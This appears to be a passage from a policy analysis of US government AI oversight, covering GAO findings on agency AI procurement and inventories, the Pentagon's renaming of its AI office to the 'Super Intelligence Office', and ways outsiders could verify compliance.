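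Some agencies let suppliers propose AI products without first defining a need. This may bring in ideas that officials would not have had, but it skips the stage when a design team learns who will use the tool and how they work now. An agency without its own experts will then struggle to notice if nobody needs the product.

Budget office guidance from 2025 requires agencies to share what they learn from AI purchases in an online library. But GAO found that the four agencies' policies did not require staff to collect these lessons. According to GAO, each agency can fix this by adding the requirement to its policy. Collins describes the policies as prohibiting staff from collecting lessons, which would be a more serious fault.

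### The Super Intelligence Office

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The change follows a September executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order's text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one and does not change existing regulations or contracts.

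The office's programmes continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps has told its staff that the new name doesn't change the rules on responsible use. Published accounts of the renaming don't mention a charter for the council or the seven vacancies, so there is no sign that the renaming has helped or harmed the work GAO criticised.

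The name could still affect the people who use the systems. At West Point, an adviser's description affected how often cadets changed their answers. Similarly, an officer may expect more of a vehicle classifier when her briefing calls it super intelligence. Nobody seems to have tested this. An easy experiment would be to show two groups the same outputs under the two names and count how many wrong outputs each group accepts.

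### What an outsider could verify

M-25-21 required agencies to post their compliance plans by the end of September 2025. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found neither a plan nor a strategy for nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies. Two of the agencies mentioned the government shutdown in their replies, so some of the documents may only have been late.

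Lists of AI systems are also public, so they can be checked the same way. A 2022 law requires agencies to publish one every year, but the Small Business Administration did not release its first until March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The agency had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021. A small firm wrongly flagged in those years could not have learned about the software from a list, because the agency had not published one.

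It is much harder to tell whether a published list is complete. According to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are 'not fully comprehensive and accurate,' GAO reports*, only five of 20 agencies had given full information about each use when GAO checked in 2023. NASA had 375 public uses by GAO's count, but the government's combined list showed 33. Outside readers had no reason to suspect that more than 300 were missing. The public knows that the Pentagon has at least 378 uses but has no official list of them because, as GAO notes, the Pentagon is exempt from the requirement.

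US agencies must publish a summary of each waiver they grant under M-25-21, so readers can judge the reasons given. But readers can't see whether an agency avoided the need for a waiver by deciding that a system wasn't high-impact. In the EU, public bodies will have to register most of their high-risk systems in a database once the postponed duties take effect, but police and border agencies will use a section that the public can't see.

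Other duties leave no public record. Nobody outside the Pentagon could have known that the council had stopped meeting or that seven posts were empty until officials told GAO. Auditors can ask for such facts, but audits take time. This one began in September 2024 and ended in October 2026, and by then the department had adopted a new strategy and launched GenAI.mil. Even Congress may have to wait for facts about individual strikes. The Minab investigation, for example, is unpublished.

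The promise that people will understand the AI they use or approve is the hardest to verify, because none of these rules defines a test of understanding. An agency can show course certificates, but these are weak evidence of how staff handle wrong advice. To let outsiders check, a government could publish three numbers for each type of system: how many people use it or approve its use, how many of them have taken a test with planted errors, and what share of the errors they caught. These numbers would not reveal a target or a claimant's file. For the most sensitive systems, the department could give the figures to GAO or a congressional committee instead.
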